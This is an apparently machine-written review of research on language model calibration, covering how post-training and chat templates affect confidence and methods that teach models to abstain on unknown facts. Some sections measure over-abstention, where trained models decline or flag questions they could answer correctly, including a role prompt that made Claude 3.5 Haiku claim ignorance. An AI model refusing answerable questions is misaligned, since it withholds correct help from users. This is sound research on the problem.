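Released models differ in both data and training methods. To separate the two, Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. On classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. On mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was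 correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

This is the clearest case of post-training that improves confidence. Supervised fine-tuning improved the model's calibration and made its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the training data also included the question of whether an answer was correct, so the model directly practiced judging its own answers to the same kinds of task. Ordinary demonstrations don't include this practice, which may be why supervised fine-tuning helped here and harmed the TÜLU 3 model. The pretraining loss calibrates a model to the text it trains on, so the model learns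 how often it is right if that text includes accurate verdicts on its answers.

Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning degraded confidence, but their results only partly support this. Calibration error fell under both methods, which they attribute to higher accuracy. The average AUC barely changed under reinforcement learning and fell slightly under DPO, though the drop on school mathematics was steep, from 0.773 to 0.629. On trivia, the AUC rose under all three methods. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so much of the damage may have happened before the experiment.

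The same study shows that confidence can be badly inflated but still informative. The model looked up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. Before post-training, it looked something up for 25% of questions at a threshold of 0.1 and 31% at 0.9, so only 6% of its confidence scores fell between those values. Its confidence still helped identify which questions needed a lookup, since looking up only the 25% raised accuracy by 9 points, about half of the 18 points gained by looking up every question. After supervised fine-tuning, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 2% to 84%, so an engineer could choose almost any balance between fewer lookups and higher accuracy.

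For models that reason at length, the effect of training also depends on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions (supervised fine-tuning), another earned a reward for correct final answers (reinforcement learning), and a third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token (on-policy distillation). They measured confidence by how sharply the next-token probabilities were concentrated.

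The researchers tested whether this confidence, measured before any reasoning, predicted which problems the model would solve by majority vote over many attempts. The average AUC was 0.594 for the starting model, 0.526 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.320 after reinforcement learning and 0.644 after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail. Its confidence was still informative, because reversing the ranking would give 0.680, the best score of the four. On the 500 problems of the largest benchmark, the reversed score would be 0.745. The measurement covers only the first token of the solution, so reinforcement learning may have changed how the model opens its answers to hard and easy problems more than how it judges them.

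The supervised model was more confident in correct solutions than in incorrect ones through almost all of its reasoning. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, stopping low-confidence attempts early cut token use by 70% and raised accuracy from 19% to 27%. After distillation, the pattern reversed partway through the reasoning, and the model ended up more confident in incorrect solutions. After reinforcement learning, confidence in correct and incorrect solutions looked the same at first and then diverged.

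The model trained with reinforcement learning had the most useful confidence by the end of its reasoning. When Li and colleagues counted only the most confident tenth of its solutions, majority-vote accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. The same filter lowered accuracy by about 5 points in the other two trained models, though part of that loss may come from having a tenth as many votes. The study covered one model and only mathematics, but its results show that reinforcement learning can make confidence in a completed solution more useful even as it makes confidence before the solution misleading.

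### The chat format's own effect

Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Most comparisons with base models therefore change the prompt as well as the weights. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the two effects separately on MMLU, using six pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. With the same plain prompt, the average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the post-trained models. Adding the chat template raised the post-trained models' error to 0.22. The change in weights therefore caused more than four-fifths of the total increase.

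Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on factual questions and also concluded that the weights matter most, but their counts do not fully support this. Llama-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 108 after post-training with a plain prompt and 637 with the chat template, so removing the template removed 85% of the increase. The share was 66% in Qwen3-8B and about half in Mistral-7B. The two studies can both be right because calibration error averages over all answers, whereas a count of answers above 95% can jump when a small rise in confidence takes many of them past that threshold.

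The template also marks whose answer the model is judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be correct, placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Models were more confident in answers from the assistant's turn. The average gap was 16 points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied widely. With phrases, it was 2.5 points in the larger Llama model and 46 in the larger Qwen model.

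Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. That reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the method. But they tested all four options of each question, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and the assistant had not chosen most of the answers placed in its turn. When most answers are wrong and the model is overconfident, anything that lowers its confidence in every answer will reduce calibration error. The result shows that the template inflates confidence, but not that moving the answer helps a model tell right answers from wrong ones.

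### Whether the signal survives

If post-training mainly inflates confidence, the computation that leads to an answer should look much the same before and after it. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by converting the activations at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B into probabilities for the options of MMLU questions. When the base and post-trained models chose the same option, their probabilities stayed close through the layers, and the post-trained model was more confident at the end. When they chose different options, their probabilities diverged sharply at an intermediate layer. Overconfidence therefore looks like inflation when the two models agree, but when they disagree, post-training has changed how the model reaches its answer.

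Luo and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to the post-trained models, choosing a single factor (the temperature) for each to bring its behaviour closer to the base model's on unlabelled questions. This removed most of the overconfidence. Calibration error fell from 0.108 to 0.029 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.167 to 0.024 in Qwen2.5-14B and from 0.238 to 0.052 in Gemma-3-27B.

This is weaker evidence of a surviving signal than it appears, because even the "60% every time" model has a low calibration error. The Brier score is more useful here. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If two sets of confidences for the same answers are equally well calibrated, the one with the lower Brier score better separates right answers from wrong ones.

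Tan and colleagues report Brier scores on TriviaQA for two ways of estimating confidence in a post-trained model's answers. The first rescales the model's own probabilities with a temperature fitted to answers marked right or wrong, without using the base model. The second gives the answers to the base model and uses its probabilities. The Brier scores were 0.170 and 0.172 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.194 and 0.195 for Olmo2-7B, and all four sets of confidences were well calibrated. After rescaling, the post-trained models' probabilities were thus about as informative as the base models', so in these two models, on trivia, post-training had inflated the probabilities but destroyed little or none of the information in them.

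The main method in *BaseCal* looks for the base model's confidence inside the post-trained model. The researchers ran both models on the same questions and answers and recorded the final-layer activation at each token. They then trained a linear map to turn the post-trained activation $h_{\text{post}}$ into the base model's activation $h_{\text{base}}$, by minimising

$$\lVert W h_{\text{post}} + b - h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2.$$

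The method rates a new answer by passing the mapped activations through the base model's output layer and averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The rest of the base model is no longer needed at this point, and the training used no information about which answers were right. On TriviaQA, the method reduced Olmo2-7B's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.058 after supervised fine-tuning, from 0.196 to 0.027 after DPO, and from 0.212 to 0.031 after reinforcement learning.

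Because the map is the same for every question, anything that distinguishes one new answer from another must come from the post-trained model's activations. A map trained on one of four datasets also worked about as well on the other three, whereas a fitted temperature lost much of its benefit. This is good evidence that the information survives in the activations. But the researchers fitted the map to the base model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the post-trained model uses that information. The information could also be mostly about which questions are hard.

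On two other question sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, the mapped confidence of Llama-3.1-8B still had calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.31. The base model's errors were almost the same when it rated the same answers directly (0.25 and 0.30), so most of the remaining error doesn't come from the map. A base model that is calibrated on its own answers may not be calibrated on answers written by its post-trained successor. Tan and colleagues also found that the answers above any given confidence threshold were more accurate when selected by mapped confidence than by the original confidence. But the mapped confidences are lower, so fewer answers pass the same threshold, and the difference in accuracy is partly due to this stricter filter.

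Hu and colleagues recovered calibration by mixing the weights of the two models. In its simplest form, the mixture is

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{post}},$$

although their main experiments moved along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. With $\lambda = 0.9$, only a tenth of the way back to the base model, Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 0.198 to 0.074, and its accuracy stayed at about 51%. On GPQA, a mixture with $\lambda = 0.7$ reduced the error from 0.320 to 0.065 and was more accurate than either parent. The cost is that models follow instructions less well as the base model's share increases.

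These mixtures show that one model can be well calibrated and keep most of the benefits of post-training. They can't show that the post-trained model had kept the base model's signal, because mixing puts some of the base model's weights back in. Giving answers to the base model can't show this either, because it would work even if post-training had completely erased the signal.

Comparing directions in the activations avoids this problem. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found a truthfulness direction in Llama-3.1-8B by subtracting its average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements from the post-trained model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy on six datasets. Its accuracy was at most about 2 points below that of a probe built from the post-trained model's direction,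 and on some datasets it was higher. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations also switched its verdicts between "true" and "false" as effectively as adding the post-trained model's own direction.

The direction that controls refusal of harmful requests did not carry over in the same way. Du and colleagues found that adding the post-trained model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. Post-training thus preserves some directions and largely replaces others. But these results concern refusal and the truth of simple statements, not the limits of a model's knowledge, so they don't settle what happens to a signal about those limits. The name-recognition directions that Ferrando and colleagues found in base models are more relevant, and they did affect abstention in the chat models.

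Huang and colleagues looked for the signal among answers that a model gives with at least 95% confidence, where it should be hardest to find. They trained probes to separate right answers from wrong ones in Mistral-7B before and after ten rounds of DPO, and the AUC near the last layer was 0.809 before and 0.804 after. They call the starting point the base model, but that model makes only about a hundred confident errors and the probes used 2,000, so the starting point had probably already been through some post-training. If so, the result shows that further DPO left the signal intact, but not how the earlier stages affected it. The calibration error of the model's output rose steadily during the same ten rounds, from 0.282 after the first to 0.410 after the last.

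It is still unclear what inside the network inflates confidence. One candidate was entropy neurons, a group of neurons in the last layers that make a model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, in base and post-trained models, so these neurons do not explain the difference. When Huang and colleagues capped the gap that DPO opens between preferred and rejected responses, the number of confident errors fell over the ten rounds instead of rising, but calibration error still grew from 0.279 to 0.363.

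## Learning to say "I don't know"

A signal about the limits of a model's knowledge helps a user only if it changes what the model writes. But a model can also report on its own knowledge, or decline to answer, without any such signal. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it could do this without any information about what it knows.

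### Asking a base model

When a web page poses a factual question, an answer usually follows, so a base model guesses at facts it hasn't learned. Asking it directly what it knows helps only a little, and Ghosh and colleagues had to discard their base model's stated confidences. Gekhman and colleagues tried a true-or-false version with Google's PaLM 2-S base model, showing it the correct answer to each question and measuring the probability it assigned to that answer being true. Low probabilities were a less reliable guide to what the model didn't know than answers sampled from it. When both methods classed the same share of facts as unknown, the model could later answer many more of the facts that the true-or-false method had classed as unknown.

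Examples in the prompt can improve a model's judgements of its own answers without changing any weights. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that these judgements were well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them. Worked examples show a model the format of the task and roughly how often answers are right. That could correct its average confidence without making it better at identifying its own mistakes.

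Changing a sentence in the prompt also changed how often models declined factual questions in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025). Models abstained most when told that they preferred admitting ignorance to risking a wrong answer. But a model that abstains more often isn't necessarily more selective, since it may also decline more of the questions it would have got right.

### Demonstrations written from someone else's knowledge

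John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can teach models to make things up. According to The Decoder, he starts from the idea that a pretrained model already stores many facts and that fine-tuning teaches it how to use them. If the model knows that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a demonstration with this answer teaches it to give answers it knows.

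Suppose a demonstration names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo, but the model has never learned the title. Training on this example teaches it to give a title even when it doesn't know one. The opposite mistake is to train a model on a wrong answer, or on "I don't know", when it could have answered correctly, which teaches it to withhold what it knows.

The people who write demonstrations cannot see which facts a model has stored, so they are likely to make both mistakes. The same problem arises when a stronger model writes demonstrations for a weaker one, and Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more often. If he is right, the best training target depends on the model, and should be *Solo* only if the model has stored information about the film and "I don't know" otherwise.

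*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (Gao, 2021) had already made this argument about any model trained to imitate a demonstrator. If the demonstrator has information the model lacks, the model guesses it and then acts as confidently as if it had seen it. If the demonstrator knows less than the model, the model imitates the demonstrator's ignorance. Gao was most worried about the first failure, because nothing in the output distinguishes a guess from knowledge.

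### Training on facts the model does not know

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of facts that were new to the model. The model learned these facts slowly, which supports Schulman's starting point. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the new facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them.

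Longer training was harmful. One model trained only on unknown facts answered 96% of highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 56% once it had memorised its whole training set. Across all the training sets, a simple linear formula fitted the test accuracy (in percent) well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U,$$

where $K$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model had fitted, and $U$ is the same share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts therefore cost about as much accuracy as fitting known ones gained. There was also a smaller loss on kinds of question that did not appear in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to give answers without any basis in its knowledge.

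The losses could also come from simple forgetting. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in newer models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts left out of the training set peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

They then used invented places to distinguish between the two explanations. If the model were picking up a general habit of guessing, any unknown fact should encourage it. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. In both cases, the model learned to assign every place to a country. Learning a million new facts reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, and by at most 4 when they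 were random identifiers.

With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for the realistic names, 7.2 points for names with one scrambled token, 3.8 points for names with two, and 2.1 points for the identifiers. Accuracy fell more when the invented names' activations in the base model were more similar to those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating each fact as a link from a pattern of activations to an answer. So learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the similarity between the two patterns.

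This is good evidence that most of the damage to existing knowledge comes from interference. But it doesn't refute Schulman's argument, which is about questions the model cannot answer, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions it could answer before training. They also reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities, but this training still includes no examples of admitting ignorance.

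The loss may also be small in ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, its accuracy on known facts ended only 2.6 points below the base model's.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found an effect closer to a learned habit. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a field of study, and taught a model about some of them through further pretraining. When the fine-tuning data for one attribute then covered only unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it knew. A small number of unknown facts did much more harm when the training set contained no known facts of the same kind.

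Dang and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model attended less to the person's name when answering. Adding a few known facts at the end of training restored much of this attention and reduced the errors. The model had probably kept many of the facts but become worse at retrieving them. One possible reason is that looking up a name helps little when every person in the training questions is unknown.

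The most direct test of Schulman's claim comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model cannot easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can still reduce its loss with one blind guess for all of them:

$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

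where $s_i$ is the training target for question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is simply the mixture of targets that appear with unfamiliar questions. To check this, they trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, choosing unfamiliar ones so that the right answer was always B or C. On new questions that were unfamiliar, the model's probabilities moved towards half B and half C. On familiar ones, it still favoured the right letter.

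Kang and colleagues then trained three models on trivia questions. They measured how familiar each question was by counting wrong answers among 12 samples from the base model.

- The first model saw the correct answer to every question. On unfamiliar test questions, it mostly gave wrong answers.
- The second saw "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions. It abstained more often as test questions became less familiar.
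- The third saw "I don't know" equally often, but on randomly chosen questions. Its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity.

The comparison supports both parts of Schulman's argument. Training on correct answers to unfamiliar questions led the first model to guess, and training on misplaced admissions of ignorance led the third to decline questions it could have answered. But Schulman also thought that imitation could teach a model how to express doubt but not when to, so reinforcement learning would have to teach that. The second model learned much of when to express doubt from imitation alone, because its labels already reflected what the base model knew. The experiment doesn't show whether the second model used a signal about its own knowledge or cues about how hard a question is in general.

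### Writing the labels for one model

These results suggest a recipe for teaching abstention, which most supervised methods follow in some form:

1. Collect factual questions with reliable answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, preferably several times.
3. Mark the samples right or wrong, and label the question as known or unknown to this model.
4. Keep the right answer as the target for known questions. For unknown ones, write "I don't know" or add an expression of doubt to the answer.
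5. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to answer "I don't know" to the facts it didn't know, which made up half of its training set. At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the correct answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per 100 test questions, the abstaining model therefore gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer right ones. Longer training didn't reduce its accuracy on the questions it answered, which stayed at 61.8%, but the other model's accuracy fell to 38.8%.

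The right place to draw the line between known and unknown isn't obvious. Training only on the best-known facts gave lower overall accuracy (40.5%) than training only on facts the model sometimes got right (43.6%). Questions near the boundary appear to help a model use knowledge it recalls unreliably, so labeling them all "I don't know" would lose this benefit.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used an early version of the recipe in *R-Tuning*. They sampled only one answer per question and compared it with the correct one. Every training target contained the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The training data therefore still included correct answers that the model had failed to give, but marked them as unsure.

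Zhang and colleagues ranked the models' answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is high when right answers come first. On unfamiliar subjects from MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 77.4 with R-Tuning and 67.4 with ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is mixed for their claim that R-Tuning teaches a general skill that carries over to new tasks. On new subjects from another dataset, it raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 78.1 to 74.6. Average precision also rises with accuracy, so a higher score does not necessarily show that a model is better at judging what it knows.

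Zhang and colleagues also tried labels that required no check against the correct answer. They sampled ten answers per question and marked the half of the questions with the most disagreement "unsure". This variant generally did better than the original. Labels based on consistency miss questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer every time, but they may still be more reliable than labels based on a single sample.

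*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used a version of the recipe when training a major model family. Meta's stated principle was that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a question about each. They then sampled several answers and had Llama 3 judge them against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers wrote a response declining to answer.

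### How often the trained models abstain wrongly

A current version, *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), uses the number of right samples as a graded score. Its authors sampled five answers per question from Llama 3.2-3B, with different examples in the prompt each time, and had another language model mark them. If $s$ is the share of right answers, the question has the weight

$$w = \frac{5s+1}{6}$$

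in fine-tuning. A question that the model always gets right counts fully, and one that it never gets right counts for a sixth as much. For questions with no right samples, the training target is the correct answer followed by a special marker for "I don't know".

The paper compares this method with R-Tuning, adapted to use the same marker. Its main result concerns over-abstention (often called over-refusal), when a model expresses doubt about correct answers. In the table below, the share of wrong answers flagged is calculated from the paper's other figures.

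| Test set | Method | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Share of flags on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| HaluEval (general) | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% | 92% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% | 83% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% | 91% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% | 48% |
| SciQ (science) | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% | 78% |

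The newer method flags far fewer right answers than R-Tuning, but it also misses many more wrong ones. On SciQ it flags only about a fifth of the model's mistakes. Much of the reduction in over-abstention therefore comes from using the marker less often. This is expected from the labels, since R-Tuning marks a question as unknown after one wrong answer, whereas the newer method requires five. The gap between how often wrong answers and right answers are flagged is larger for the newer method on HaluEval and MedQA but smaller on SciQ, so it is not consistently more selective.

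The quality of the labels matters too. When the researchers accepted only answers that matched the reference exactly, they classed 67% of the HaluEval questions as never answered correctly, compared with 48% when a language model marked the answers. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. A model trained on the exact-match labels flagged 25% of its correct answers instead of 11%, much as Schulman's argument predicts for a model trained on "I don't know" responses to questions it can answer.

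The model also over-abstained less than R-Tuning on two datasets it had not trained on, at rates of 17% and 20% compared with 71% and 73%. Its accuracy fell only slightly. On HaluEval, 29.8% of its answers, including those with the marker, were right, compared with 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

Because the marker comes after an answer, this method trains the model to report on its own knowledge more than to abstain. An application that needs abstention would have to hide the marked answers. Putting the marker last helps because the model can use what it has just written to judge whether it knew the answer. In the researchers' tests, placing the marker first or using it in place of the answer gave worse results overall.

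### When the words do not follow the signal

Training can link a signal to an expression of doubt in some settings but not others. When Aijaz and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B about Arabic Wikipedia facts it didn't know, it expressed ignorance on 51.5% of them in Arabic but only 5.0% in English. All five models they tested expressed ignorance more often in Arabic, though the size of the gap varied.

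The model answered nearly all the English questions about facts it didn't know, even though a probe on its activations could separate known facts from unknown ones. But the probe pooled data from the two languages, so the signal may have been weaker in English.

More careful training in Arabic probably does not explain the difference. Arabic is not among the eight languages that Llama 3 supports, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that Meta did not optimise the models for others. The Arabic figure may also include facts that the model knew but did not give. Aijaz and colleagues never counted an answer as right if it expressed ignorance, so they would label a fact unknown if the model consistently declined to give it. They found that very few answers expressing ignorance also contained the right answer, but that check cannot detect a known fact when the model says only "I don't know".

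A model can also answer "I don't know" to a question it can answer correctly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When it was given no role, or told it was a graduate student, it correctly answered $3\sqrt{3}$. In the preschool role, features related to young children had strengthened the "I don't know" features.

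The difficulty of the question also mattered. A feature for hard problems was active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25, which the model answered even when playing a preschooler. When the researchers strengthened that feature on the easier question, the model became more likely to decline. The study is preliminary and covers one prompt, but here a monitor that treated active "I don't know" features as a sign of missing knowledge would have been wrong.

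A model can also develop an internal signal before it learns to report it. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tracked both the signal and the report through the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, strongly disturbed its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it to identify that sentence. They also trained a probe to identify the sentence from the activations just before the model answered.

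After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model's answers 89.6%. The model therefore learned to report the information without any post-training, but only well after a probe could read it. The gap depended heavily on where the researchers added the disturbance. When they added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's answers were right only 37.7% of the time.

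Locating a disturbance is a different task from judging whether one knows a fact. A probe could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even before training, because a strong disturbance leaves a trace even in a network with random weights. An untrained network has no facts to recall, so a signal about factual knowledge has to develop during training, and could do so at a different point. The released base model had also been through midtraining, so predicting ordinary text may not have been enough to teach it to report what the probe could detect.

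## Whether fine-tuning installs self-knowledge or exposes it

A model that guesses at everything can learn from fine-tuning to say "I don't know" mostly when it doesn't know. Fine-tuning might do this by exposing a signal the base model already had, by assembling one from simpler signals, or by installing one that nobody could have read from the base model. The best current evidence is that it both exposes a general signal of how strongly the model favours one answer and installs a record of which kinds of familiar question the model gets right.

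### The case for exposing

The argument that fine-tuning only exposes an existing signal has three premises:

1. The base model has an internal signal that predicts its errors.
2. The fine-tuned model's reports depend on that signal.
3. Fine-tuning uses too few examples to build such a signal from nothing.

Probes and adapters on base models support the first premise, though much of the signal they detect reflects how hard a question would be for any model. When researchers removed that cue by testing only questions on which two models or two checkpoints disagreed, a small model-specific signal remained for facts, so the premise still holds.

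The second premise is harder to establish, because a model's report can correlate with a signal without depending on it. The fine-tuned model might instead have picked up cues from its training labels, such as which subjects tend to come with "I don't know". The best evidence against this is that steering Gemma's chat model along directions found in its base model changed how often it abstained. This shows that abstention can depend on a signal from pretraining, at least for the names of people and things, but it doesn't show the same for whole questions.

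The third premise relies on the small size of the training set, which rules out a memorised list of known facts but not a rule about difficulty. A thousand answers marked right or wrong carry at most 1,000 bits of information, and a model has stored far more than 1,000 facts, so the marks carry too little information to identify the facts it knows. But a rule such as "questions about obscure people are usually too hard" takes few examples to learn and also works on new subjects. A model's success at judging which questions it can answer on new subjects therefore doesn't prove that most of what it uses came from pretraining.

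### The case for installing

On one view, a model has to learn the limits of its knowledge from fine-tuning. No text describes which questions a particular model will get wrong. Each wrong prediction during pretraining changes the weights, but the model never has to predict whether it will be wrong. Graded answers in fine-tuning show which questions it gets wrong.

However, pretraining does put some indirect pressure on models to learn their limits. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a model can only reach a low loss if the probabilities of its answers match how often those answers are right, and such probabilities are already information about the model's limits.

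A second argument that fine-tuning installs self-knowledge is that stated confidence is often nearly useless before it, and a probe on a frozen model can do much worse than a model with adapted weights. But the model may already have had the information in a form that the prompt or the probe missed.

Four comparisons help to separate the two accounts, although each can mislead.

| Comparison | If fine-tuning exposes a signal | If it installs one | How it can mislead |
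|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe against adapted weights | The probe does about as well | Only adapted weights work | Adapting may just move information to where a probe can read it |
| Number of examples | A few hundred or thousand are enough | Results keep improving with more | Rules about difficulty also need few examples |
| New topics | The skill carries over | It stays near the training topics | Rules about difficulty also carry over |
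| Another model's labels | A model learns its own errors more easily | It learns both equally well | A stronger model may learn both better |

### Teaching models to predict their own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, made two of these comparisons at Anthropic, using pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it, together with all the model's weights, to predict P(IK), the probability of "I know", from the question alone. They had also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

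The table below gives the AUC of P(IK) for the largest model, after training on trivia only and after training on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code together. Neither training set included the school mathematics problems in the last row.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
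| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia helped on every other task, which is evidence that fine-tuning exposes self-knowledge. But the transfer was weak except on arithmetic, where difficulty can probably be judged from the size of the numbers. The overall level of confidence transferred even less well than the ranking of questions by confidence. On story completion, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always giving 50%.

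P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although it was trained only on bare questions. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Correct hints for mathematics problems raised P(IK) more than incorrect ones, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. A memorised record of easy and hard topics could not produce these changes. But an outsider who read the same article could also see that it contained the answer, so the result doesn't require privileged access.

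To look for privileged access, Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on trivia questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 48% on the questions that only B got right and 41% on those that only A got right. Each model was slightly more confident on the questions that it alone could answer.

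They then trained each model to predict the other's success as well as its own. Both models reached an AUC of 0.863 when predicting A's success. When predicting B's, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. Averaging over both prediction tasks cancels any general advantage one model has as a starting point. The average AUC is 0.868 for predicting a model's own success and 0.855 for predicting the other's, so nearly all of what P(IK) learned was available to a different model.

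Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, added the comparison with a frozen model. They worked with LLaMA-2 7B and 13B and Mistral 7B, in base and chat versions, and about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets. Their method rates an answer that the model has already given, so unlike P(IK) it can also draw on the answer itself. They tried three versions:

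- a small network that read the last layer of the frozen model
- the same network, with low-rank adapters that could change the model's own activations
- adapters alone, trained to answer a written question about whether the answer was correct.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the frozen version beat confidence obtained by prompting. On an open-ended version of the same questions, good results required adapters. After training on multiple-choice questions, the adapters with a written question also worked on open-ended ones, while the frozen version did not. These adapters even beat a frozen version trained on open-ended questions.

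This is inconclusive evidence that fine-tuning installs self-knowledge, because the frozen version read only the last layer, where activations mainly serve to predict the next token. The adapters could have brought forward information from earlier layers. Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on numerical summaries of the text from separate embedding models, which had no access to LLaMA or Mistral. These classifiers did about as well as the frozen version, so the frozen version had probably learned little beyond how difficult questions are in general.

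The small number of examples needed suggests that fine-tuning exposes self-knowledge the model already has. A thousand graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000, and the benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. The results also held for social science questions, which were almost absent from the training data.

In another experiment, they measured how much of this came from a rule about question difficulty. They kept each label but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect option, so that only patterns in the questions could predict the labels. A model trained this way did about as well as the frozen version and much worse than one trained on the real answers. Fine-tuning had therefore taught the model something about both difficulty and checking answers.

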